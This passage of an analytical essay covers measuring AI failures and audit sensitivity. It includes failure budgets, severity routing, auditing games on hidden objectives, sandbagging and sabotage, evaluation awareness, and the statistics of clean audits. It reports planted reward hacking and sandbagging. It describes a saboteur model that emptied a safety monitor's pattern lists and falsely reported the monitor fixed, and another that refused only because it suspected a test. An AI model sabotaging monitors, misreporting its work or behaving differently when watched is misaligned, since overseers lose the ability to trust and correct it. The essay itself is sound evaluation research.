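The failure budget that Bajaj proposes relies on observed counts. An operator assigns each use of a model to a risk class, and the class sets the maximum weighted number of failures per 1,000 requests: 1 for decision-critical uses such as credit decisions, 5 for customer-facing ones, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as 3, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The share of the budget in use is:

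use = (weighted failures observed ÷ thousands of requests) ÷ budget

The status is healthy below 50% of the budget, elevated from 50% to 80%, a warning from 80% to 100%, and a breach above 100%. The budget is useful because legal, product and engineering staff must agree on a tolerable failure rate before they choose a model, and because it allows less failure where mistakes have worse consequences.

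Bajaj's example contains an error. A credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure, for a weighted count of 5. That is 0.05 per 1,000 requests, or 5% of a budget of 1, which she classes as healthy. Her summary table lists 50% and a warning, although under her thresholds 50% would only be elevated. The chatbot's 0.16% in the same table matches the formula, so the mistake seems to be confined to the credit row.

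The more serious problem is that the formula leaves out unobserved failures, however severe they are. Suppose the insurer puts its agent in the decision-critical class and rates each wrong refusal as high. The 30 wrong refusals in a quarter make a weighted total of 60, or 2 per 1,000 claims, so the agent uses 200% of its budget. If the audit finds one, the reported use is about 7%. In most quarters the audit finds none and the insurer reports 0%, as it would every quarter if it stopped auditing.

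Bajaj says that teams with decision-critical uses must be able to detect failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and believes that failures of evaluation are substantially undercounted in her own incident data. But the formula has no term for detection, so a team that ignores her requirement gets a better result than one that meets it. Dividing the rate of each kind of failure by the share detected would help, as long as the report also gave that share, because a rate of 0% means little if the audit could have detected only 1.6% of the failures.

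### When the rating decides who looks

Severity ratings can also determine how closely people examine a system. Boston and colleagues adapted such a scheme from MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety.

| Level | What the failure does | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Escalate at once and halt automated processing |
| L2, critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses important findings | A person reviews it before anyone relies on the result |
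| L3, marginal | Leaves results degraded but usable | Periodic sampling |
| L4, negligible | Has minimal effect | Automatic handling, or deferral |

Their full method also considers probability and exposure, but they had no basis for estimating either in the test on synthetic accounting documents, so they used severity alone. The scheme sent 243 of 10,453 findings to people. Of these, 220 came from a quirk of the simulator, which had counted hidden system files as missing documents. The other 10,210 findings were all L3 and went to automated tracking without human review, although the scheme prescribes periodic sampling for that level. Each monitor had a preset severity, so a finding's level depended more on which monitor had fired than on the harm in that case. The routing probably did little harm in this test, because the planted errors left no trace that would have helped a reviewer find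 them. On a more mature system, a serious error reported by an L3 monitor could end up among thousands of findings that nobody reads.

The sorting is useful because nobody can investigate 10,000 findings with equal care, but it becomes a problem if a hidden failure starts with too low a rating. The original standard also classes a loss below $100,000 as negligible and one from $100,000 to $1 million as marginal. If the insurer rates a wrong refusal by harm per event, the $2,000 loss is negligible, so the insurer would handle it automatically and never send a reviewer. The fault would then cost $20,000 a month indefinitely, passing $100,000 after five months and $1 million after just over four years. If the insurer instead rates the fault by total harm under the quarterly audit, the loss is $127,000, which is marginal and justifies the sampling.

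Rating a failure by its total harm can also produce a rating that is too low. If reviewers checked every claim and found the fault within a day, the loss would be $670 and the rating negligible, and the insurer could use that as a reason to stop checking. To avoid this, a rater should estimate the harm the failure would do without the inspection that the rating is meant to justify.

Even a correct rating can become too low once audit results influence it. Suppose the quarterly audit finds nothing, which happens 62% of the time when the fault is present, and a manager responds by cutting the sample from 600 claims to 200. The audit's chance of finding the fault falls from 38% to 15%, the mean window grows to about 19 months, and the loss grows to about $376,000. Most later audits will also find nothing, giving the manager what looks like more evidence for the lower rating.

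### What a penalty for poor detection rewards

Operators respond to how they are rated. If severity means harm per event and frequency is based on observed cases, a better monitor can only make an operator look worse. For example, an insurer that starts catching its agent's wrong refusals might report 10 a month, while a competitor with the same agent and no monitor reports none. A penalty for poor detectability partly corrects this incentive, because the insurer gets a better rating for installing the monitor and the competitor has to explain why it has found none.

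The same penalty rewards an operator for overstating what its monitors catch. For example, the insurer could truthfully write that its reviewers recognise 80% of wrong refusals, and a rater could mistake that figure for the sensitivity of the whole audit, which is 38%. The estimated window would then shrink from 6.4 to 2.25 months and the estimated loss from $127,000 to $45,000, with no change in how the insurer works. Undetected failures provide no evidence against such a claim, so exaggeration is hardest to detect when an operator's monitors are worst.

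Total harm and the decision tree have this weakness too, because both depend on an estimate of detection that usually comes from the operator. A regulator could follow the default in OWASP's score for AI agents and give no credit for a safeguard until the operator has shown that it works. This would remove most of the reward for exaggeration, but it would also penalize some honest operators. A small insurer with a good monitor but no money to test it would get the same rating as one with no monitor.

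## How often do audits find failures that are known to be there?

A rule that gives no credit for an unproven safeguard is fair only if operators can prove that a safeguard works. To test an audit, one group plants a failure in a system, auditors who know nothing about the failure search the system, and the organisers count how often they find it. Some systems should have no planted failure, because otherwise an auditor who reported a failure in every system would get a perfect score.

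The insurer could test its reviewers this way. Suppose it slips 50 wrong refusals into the files for rechecking, along with 50 correct refusals of invalid claims, which the example otherwise leaves out. If the reviewers overturn 40 of the wrong refusals, their sensitivity for a single failing case is 80%. If they also overturn 5 of the correct ones, their false-alarm rate is 10%. The test would not measure the whole audit's sensitivity of 38%, because that also depends on how many wrong refusals turn up among the 600 claims. To measure the audit's sensitivity directly, the insurer would have to plant a fault in the agent and run complete audits.

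AI researchers mostly test complete audits. They train a language model to misbehave in a particular way and hand it to auditors, an exercise they call an auditing game.

### From four human teams to thousands of automated runs

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or gaming the scores used in its training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors detected this objective.

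Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. AI agents can repeat it because each run starts afresh. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an investigator agent that played the same game using chat, data analysis and tools for examining the model's internals. It succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and often fixated on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. That improvement is smaller than it sounds, because if runs succeeded independently, just four would have a 43% chance of including a correct answer. Either the agents tend to miss the objective for the same reasons, or the agent that pools their findings has trouble picking out the correct answer. Anthropic also developed the agent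 on the same game, which may have made the results look better than they would on a new model.

Of Anthropic's other two agents, one held hundreds of conversations with each test model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it left people with many suspicious transcripts to read. The other built a test for a behaviour from a description of it, and in 88% of runs the test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but an audit is clearly much easier when the auditor knows what to look for.

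AuditBench is the largest of these experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or deferring to users who are wrong, each in four versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained all 56 models not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model and in 58.0% with the best tool. The scoring was lenient, because the agent could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be right. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, because every model had a planted behaviour.

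An audit that finds nothing has missed a planted failure only if the model actually has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested for this in 13 of the smaller models that Sheshadri and colleagues released alongside their main set. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only 7 passed. The paper's auditing method worked on all 7, but the test had already removed the models whose behaviour was weakest. There is less doubt about the main set, because all 56 models showed their planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

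### Two games with innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could so that it seems less capable or less dangerous. A team of three or four auditors received five models and had to decide which were sandbagging. Two were, and the other three were not but had odd habits that could mislead an auditor.

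In the first phase, the team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It caught the sandbagging model it had missed, but its verdicts were still wrong for three of the five models.

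Anthropic had a better result when it tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then reviewed the results and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

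| Game | Auditors | Models | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | One with a hidden objective | 3 of 4 teams | No innocent model |
| Anthropic | AI agents, single or pooled | The same model | 13% single, 42% pooled | No innocent model |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent, by chat or with the best tool | 56 with planted behaviours | 35.5% by chat, 58.0% with the tool | No innocent model |
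| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | One human team | 2 sandbaggers, 3 innocent | 1 of 5 correct | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same team, with training allowed | The same models | 2 of 5 correct | At least 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person and an AI agent | 3 saboteurs, 2 innocent | 5 of 5 correct | 0 of 2 |

The opponents differed more between the last two games than the auditors' effort did. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a rival team built its models to defeat the auditors. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteur models to do damage but didn't train them to hide from an audit, and some of the models' intentions were written in their reasoning. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the lists of patterns that the monitor searched for and reported the problem as fixed.

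Both games are also very small. An audit that catches only 40% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about once in sixteen attempts. Taylor and colleagues say that they cannot estimate detection rates from one team and ten models, including those in an easier practice game. The auditors missed a sandbagger even in that practice game.

### Why repeating the same audit may not help

AuditBench has enough runs to show how much sensitivity varies between failures. Using only chat, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. Its success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which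 had learned from example conversations and had more effective training against confessing.

This spread affects how much an operator gains from a second or third audit. If every fault had a 35.5% chance of being found in each audit, three audits would find 73% of the faults. If audits always found some faults and never found the others, three audits would find no more faults than one audit would. The models in AuditBench fall between these extremes. The insurer's exposure window would therefore be longer than the mean of 6.4 months for a fault that the reviewers' method tends to miss.

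Changing the audit method can improve detection more than repeating the same method. In one of the models, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using chat, and in 15 of 16 runs using either of two better tools.

### What more access buys

Auditors with the least access to a model can only send it prompts and read its answers. Others may also be able to examine its activations (the numbers it computes internally), search its training data, or train it further.

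In AuditBench, the five tools that used a model's internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on the models with stronger training against confessing. The three best tools needed only the audited model's outputs. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent every answer.

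In the Marks game, by contrast, Anthropic found that tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success. The two results may be compatible, because Sheshadri and colleagues modelled one of their training methods on that game, and tools for examining internals helped most on models trained that way.

In the sandbagging game, activation-based detectors correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tests, which made them much more useful than reading transcripts. But they also responded to quirks in models that weren't sandbagging, and the auditors couldn't tell which warnings to trust.

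Letting auditors train the models had the clearest effect. Taylor and colleagues restored every sandbagger in the game to its full ability by training it on one correctly answered example from the test. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement does not prove that a model was. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, because the training brings out the ability in either case. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for this purpose. However, it works only on abilities that a test can score, so the insurer could not use it to find out whether its agent misreads a clause.

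An insurer that rents its model from a supplier may have access only to prompts and answers. AuditBench suggests that this is less limiting than it appears if the auditor takes care to vary the prompts. The sandbagging game gives reason for caution, because auditors who relied on answers missed a model that was sandbagging and flagged others that were not.

### Good tools in the hands of a poor investigator

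Developers often test an auditing tool on its own, for example by checking whether its output contains a clue to the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which did well in such tests often failed to help an auditing agent in a full investigation. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents neglected some tools. In two thirds of the runs that let the agent have the model continue raw text instead of answering in a chat, the agent never tried it, although an automated version of the same technique was the most successful tool in the experiment.

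Other tools distracted the agent. Summaries from an automated testing program called Petri raised detection of the deferring habit from 17 runs to 41 but lowered detection of the animal welfare behaviour from 60 to 37. In runs where the agent read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as when it had only chat, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. The agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% with the summaries. It was lower still, at 22.3%, with a tool meant to make models more honest, because the tool often led them to admit to faults they did not have.

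Sometimes the agent had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model grew more and more excited as a conversation went on. The summaries described this plainly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

The agent was a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. However, Anthropic's sabotage test had a similar problem at a larger scale. The automated system scored individual conversations well and almost always detected the sabotage. But for two of the three sabotaging models, the final report left these findings out, and the average scores looked no worse than those of the non-sabotaging models. Thousands of conversations with minor oddities had obscured the evidence. The human auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

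Even if a clause-checking program spots errors in sample letters, the insurer would still have to compare how many planted faults its reviewers find with and without the program.

### How often a detector misses a single case

An automated detector could recheck all 10,000 claims a month instead of a sample, so its chance of catching any one failure matters a great deal. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial detector called Jev on ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, invented facts, privacy violations, social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used 44 existing benchmarks and 7,193 cases from five small language models.

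The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. With one general question per benchmark, Jev had a median AUROC of 0.886.

The number of failures a detector misses depends on how high a score must be before it raises a flag, so AUROC alone doesn't give a miss rate. Guo and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of failures that the detector flags with the share of flags that are correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the median F1 was 0.706. A detector with that F1 misses about 29% of failures if it raises exactly as many flags as there are failures. Jev raised too few flags on some benchmarks, so it probably missed more there. When the researchers used ten labelled cases to set the threshold, the median F1 rose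 to 0.793, or about 21% missed on the same assumption. However, this adjustment made the results slightly worse on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels.

Some failures are easier to detect than others, largely because of what information the detector has. Harmful answers are usually recognisable from the text. On StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests with human labels, Jev reached an AUROC of 0.971. On a benchmark for leaked secrets, it scored 0.79, or 0.95 when it was also given the list of secrets.

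The most relevant result for the insurer comes from a sycophancy benchmark, where Jev scored 0.540 without the correct answers and 0.941 with them. Guo and colleagues treat this as a defect in the benchmark, because its labels record whether an answer is wrong, not whether the model gave in to the user. But a wrong refusal is also a wrong answer, so a detector without an independent source of correct decisions may do little better than chance at finding one.

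Researchers usually measure detectors against labels from people or from another AI model, and both make mistakes. On one benchmark, two AI judges with the same instructions agreed barely more often than chance. Human reviewers' misses are harder to count because their judgement is normally the standard that others are measured against, but how often they agree with each other gives some evidence. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, human labellers' agreement was 0.736 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about the same as Jev's agreement with a single labeller. Some of those labellers must have been wrong, and harmful answers are easier to recognise than a misread insurance clause. The reviewers' 80% in the running example is an assumption that a real insurer would have to test.

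A detector can still help people choose which decisions to check. When Guo and colleagues kept only the half of the decisions that Jev was most confident about, median accuracy rose from 79% to 93%. An operator could accept those decisions and have people check the rest. However, all the cases came from small models, and a more capable model may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

### When a model recognises a test

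Audits rely on a system behaving the same way during testing as it does in use, but language models can often distinguish between the two. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model classified 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best, so the ability seems to be growing.

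These figures are closer to an upper limit than a description of normal behaviour, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Small differences between models also mean little. All the models tended to classify conversations by Claude models as real use, so the choice of transcripts could change the ranking.

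Some models mention unprompted that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite the system card (the developer's safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. They regard such figures as a lower limit on awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Awareness of being tested can bias an audit in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. For example, a supposed employee pressed one of Anthropic's saboteurs to release another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur refused, after reasoning that the request might be a test and that a refusal might earn it more freedom for later sabotage. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour.

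It is less certain how often awareness changes behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered or removed models' internal signals of awareness and their safety-related behaviour changed, which is good evidence that awareness can be a cause. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites evidence that the effect is often small. In a 2025 experiment led by Sheshadri, only 5 of 25 models showed a gap of more than one percentage point between their behaviour when they appeared to be observed and when they did not. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that the awareness a model puts into words has a limited effect on its behaviour. Models commonly recognise tests, but whether they act on that recognition seems to vary from model to model. Because results for one model are a poor guide to another, an auditor would need to check both in the model being audited.

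The insurer's reviewers avoid most of this problem by rechecking real claims. If the insurer planted invented claims to test the agent, it would lose some of that advantage, because an invented claim might be too tidy or refer to a street that does not exist.

### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

Every success rate in the auditing games comes from failures that researchers planted. The best argument for planting them is that nothing else reveals what auditors miss, since records of natural failures include only the ones that somebody found. There is also some evidence that skill at finding planted failures carries over to natural ones, because Anthropic's agents also found unusual behaviours in Claude Opus 4 that nobody had planted. Some planted failures may even be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to sandbag may be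 harder to catch than models that pick up the habit by accident, because the directly trained models do not need to reason about sandbagging where an auditor could read it.

Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training the model briefly on a narrow set of examples, which changes a small and recognisable part of its internals. Tools that read activations can pick up this trace, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, but a natural failure may not leave one.

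Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the idea on failures that arose by themselves. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator pick out unexpected behaviour and edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error. In another case, a model converting a user's code to a different programming language replaced the user's data with a sine wave, so the result, like a wrong refusal, had the right form but the wrong content.

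Karvonen and colleagues then asked another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, with and without tools that read the first model's activations. None of the three tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same with models from two other companies. The same kinds of tools had helped auditors in earlier games with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to what the tools can detect. A planted behaviour often shows up as an out-of-place concept, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural failure is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, which the tools list among many other parts without connecting it to the error.

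This is strong evidence against assuming that a tool that succeeds on planted failures will also succeed on natural ones, but it doesn't show how well audits find natural failures. The predictor was told what the failure was and had to judge its cause, whereas an auditor has to discover the failure first. The experiment also covered only failures that a change of wording can switch on or off. These can be investigated with a cheaper method, which cost roughly $1 to $2 for a full investigation. The insurer could do something similar with a wrong refusal by changing one detail of the claim at a time until the agent pays. But it would first have to find a wrong refusal, and nobody knows how many failures the AI investigator missed in its own search.

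The insurer's fault is also rarer. It affects 1 valid claim in 1,000, so it is much harder to come across than a planted behaviour that appears in more than half of the relevant answers. Anthropic's auditor did catch saboteurs that rarely did anything blatant outside Anthropic's own work, but it used about 2,100 conversations per model, which were designed to provoke trouble. In 2,100 ordinary claims, the insurer could expect about two wrong refusals, with about a one in eight chance that there would be none. Provoking the fault would improve those odds, but the insurer would need some idea of which claims the agent gets wrong.

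## What does an audit that finds nothing show?

When the insurer's agent has the fault, the quarterly audit still finds nothing 62% of the time, so a clean audit is weak evidence that the agent works properly. A sample of cases can put an upper bound on how often the agent is likely to fail, but a fault that a model either has or lacks, such as a hidden objective, requires a different calculation.

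### The highest failure rate that fits a clean sample

Suppose reviewers check n cases, recognise each failing case with probability s and never raise a false alarm. The agent fails at an unknown rate p.

1. One check reveals a failure with probability ps.
2. All n checks reveal nothing with probability (1 − ps)^n.
3. That probability falls to 5% when ps is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.
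4. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/(ns).

For the insurer, n is 600 and s is 0.8, so the limit is 0.62%, about six times the true rate of 0.1%. At 0.62%, the agent would wrongly refuse 62 claims a month and cost claimants about $124,000. If the rate were higher than the limit, a clean audit would happen less than one time in twenty. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

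A safety claim states that a system's risk is below some level. To support a safety claim that fewer than 0.1% of valid claims go wrong, reviewers would have to check about 3,750 claims, more than six quarterly audits cover, and find no failures. To be likely to pass this test, the agent would have to fail much less often than that. An agent that fails on exactly 0.1% of valid claims would pass one time in twenty, and an agent with an 80% chance of passing could fail on only about one in 13,000.

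*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports a real record of almost the same size. Language models translated plain-language descriptions into SysML v2, a modelling language for engineers, and revised their output until it passed a conformance check. All 604 cases eventually passed, which gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on the failure rate. The paper applies this limit only to cases from the same mixture of models and prompts. The calculation omits s because it counts only what the check rejects as a failure. A translation that passed the check but misread the description would presumably count as a success.

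Medical researchers use the same rule without s. If none of n patients in a trial has a side effect, they put the upper limit on its rate at 3/n. When a drug is reported to have no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The 3/n rule accounts only for the number of patients. Including s is a crude way to allow for thoroughness, and leaving it out would lower the insurer's limit to 0.5%.

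### Cases that the sample leaves out

The formula assumes that the n cases are drawn independently from the cases the safety claim covers. Suppose storm damage accounts for a tenth of the insurer's claims, but the reviewers happen to check only claims from calm weeks. Their clean audit limits the failure rate only for the other nine tenths. The agent could still be refusing every storm claim, so the upper limit on the failure rate for all claims is 10.6%. A random sample from the whole year would lower that limit, but checking more claims from calm weeks would hardly change it.

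Repeating a test on the same case adds less evidence than testing a new case. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran safety prompts three times on each of several models. In 81.7% of the prompt and model pairs, no run failed, while several prompts failed all three times. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, three runs on each of 200 prompts count as 200 cases, not 600. The upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result is then 1.5% instead of 0.5%.

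Even a perfectly representative sample can be too small to reveal failures that are likely to occur in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a deployed model often handles orders of magnitude more queries than its developers tested. If the insurer's agent made a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 claims, one audit would have about a 0.5% chance of finding it, but the agent would have a 70% chance of making it within a year.

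It is harder to judge how well a test result applies to deployment when the harm takes several steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four milestones, such as an AI agent acquiring its own computing resources. Evaluators start the agent at each milestone ten times, and it never passes any of them. At 97.5% confidence, this result supports the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts if every setback sends it back to the beginning, but within only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress. Both figures also assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test provides no evidence for this.

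### A fault that belongs to the whole model

For a fault that a model either has or lacks, Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains after a clean audit:

probability after = π(1 − d) ÷ (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

Here π is the probability, before the audit, that the model has the fault (the prior), and d is the sensitivity of the whole audit. The formula again assumes no false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have the fault, so π is 10%. An audit with a sensitivity of 75% catches 75 of them. The other 25 are among the 925 models with clean audits, so a model with a clean audit still has a 25/925, or 2.7%, chance of having the fault. With a sensitivity of 40%, close to the insurer's 38%, that chance is 60/960, or 6.3%.

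An auditor could take the 75% from the best-known experiment with human auditors, in which three of the four teams found the hidden objective. But three successes in four trials are consistent with any sensitivity from roughly 19% to 99%, at the 95% confidence level. A clean audit would reduce the 10% to about 0.1% if the sensitivity were 99%, but only to 8.3% if it were 19%.

The count is useful only if all four teams carried out the same kind of audit. Suppose three teams could search the model's training data and the fourth, which failed, could only chat with the model. The first kind of audit would then have three successes in three trials, which fits any sensitivity above 29%, and the second would have a single failure, which fits almost any sensitivity. Pooling the results would give a figure that describes neither kind of audit. For example, on one of Sheshadri and colleagues' models,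 auditing by chat succeeded in 1 of 16 trials and auditing with a better tool succeeded in 15 of 16. Pooling those trials would give 50%, which is wrong for both methods.

Even a large experiment may not supply the right sensitivity, because sensitivity varies so much between models. Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group of models, but on the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. They recommend staying uncertain about which group future models will resemble. A clean audit lowers a 10% prior to 1.5% if sensitivity is 86.6%, but only to 8.0% if it is 22.2%, the average over all tools on the hardest group.

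### What a second clean audit adds

If two audits each have a sensitivity of 75% and miss faults independently, they both miss a fault one time in sixteen. Two clean results then reduce the probability of a fault from 10% to 0.7%. If the second audit has exactly the same weaknesses as the first, the probability stays at 2.7%, where it was after one clean result.

Between these extremes, a method may be unable to reveal some faults, just as a proof test never reveals some valve faults. The middle column of the table assumes that the method cannot detect a fifth of possible faults and that each audit has a 94% chance of finding any other fault, so a single audit still has a sensitivity of 75%.

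| Clean audits in a row | Independent misses | A fifth of faults invisible | Identical weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| No limit | 0% | 2.2% | 2.7% |

No number of clean audits can rule out the invisible faults, which make up 2 percentage points of the original 10%. Only a different method can do that, such as telephoning claimants instead of rereading their files.

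Uncertainty about the method's sensitivity has a similar effect. Suppose the sensitivity is equally likely to be 50% or 100%, which averages 75%. One clean audit leaves a 2.7% chance that the failure is present, as before. Two clean audits leave a 1.4% chance, twice the figure for a known sensitivity of 75%, because if the sensitivity is only 50%, both audits are more likely to miss the failure.

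AI auditors may share more weaknesses than their different names suggest. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two answers. Their main group had ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of prompt each, and the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

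effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For the ten judges, the result is about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so when one is wrong, another has about a 60% chance of being wrong too. If two audits with a sensitivity of 75% missed faults with the same correlation, the chance of a fault after two clean results would be 1.8%, instead of 0.7% if their misses were independent. This is only an illustration, because comparing two answers is a different task from searching for a hidden fault.

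Researchers disagree about whether it helps to choose an auditor from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from the same company and from different ones. Researchers agree more about the effect of capability. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Mixing strong and weak judges can make their errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the mixed group was right slightly less often than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so the added independence did not make up for the small models' lower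 accuracy.

### After an update

Once the supplier replaces the model, the insurer needs to allow for faults that came with the new version. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they try to show that a country is free of a disease, because an infection can arrive the day after a clean survey. *Combining information from surveys of several species* deals with a parasitic tapeworm that nobody had recorded in Sweden, Finland or mainland Norway. After each year's clean surveys, its authors apply Bayes' rule and then add back the chance of a new introduction:

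next prior = P + i − Pi

P is the probability of infection after the clean surveys, and i is the chance that the infection arrives during the following year. For an AI system, i would be the chance that an update introduces a fault.

Suppose i is 5%. A clean audit with 75% sensitivity leaves a probability of 2.7%, the next update raises it to 7.6%, and another clean audit lowers it to 2.0%. If the cycle continues, the probability settles at i/d, or 6.7%, before each audit and at about 1.8% after each clean one. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, a study of polio monitoring in Australia, describes the same limit on how much confidence a run of clean results can give.

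The insurer's own audit, with its sensitivity of 38%, is too weak to keep the probability from rising after repeated updates. The first clean audit lowers it from a prior of 10% to 6.4%. If every quarter then brings an update and another clean audit, the probability after each audit climbs towards 8.6%.

Estimating i is difficult. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* put the monthly risk of polio returning to Nigeria at around 1 in 1,000, partly because every other African country was already free of the virus. An insurer has no comparable record of what its supplier's updates do. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that old data are often a poor guide to a changed system. It recommends asking experts how much the change is likely to alter the system's reliability, but the experts on a rented model probably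 work for its supplier.

### When auditors raise false alarms

If auditors sometimes flag healthy models, a flag doesn't prove that a model has a fault. Among the same 1,000 models, auditors with a sensitivity of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 20% would flag 75 faulty models and 180 healthy ones, so a flagged model would have only a 29% chance of having the fault. A clean result would also be slightly weaker evidence, leaving a 3.4% chance of a fault instead of 2.7%. False-alarm rates are at least as uncertain as sensitivities. In Anthropic's sabotage test, the auditor flagged neither of the two harmless models, but an auditor with a false-alarm rate of 78% would also flag neither one time in twenty.

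When failures are rare, an audit can easily raise more false alarms than it finds real failures. Suppose the insurer replaces its reviewers with an AI judge that recognises 80% of wrong refusals but also marks 1% of correct decisions as wrong. In 600 claims, it would raise about 6 false alarms and find, on average, half a real failure. It would flag nothing in only about one audit in 700, so a clean report would be a reason to check whether the judge was working.

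Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of error with a formula from 1978. In terms of failures, it is:

estimated failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

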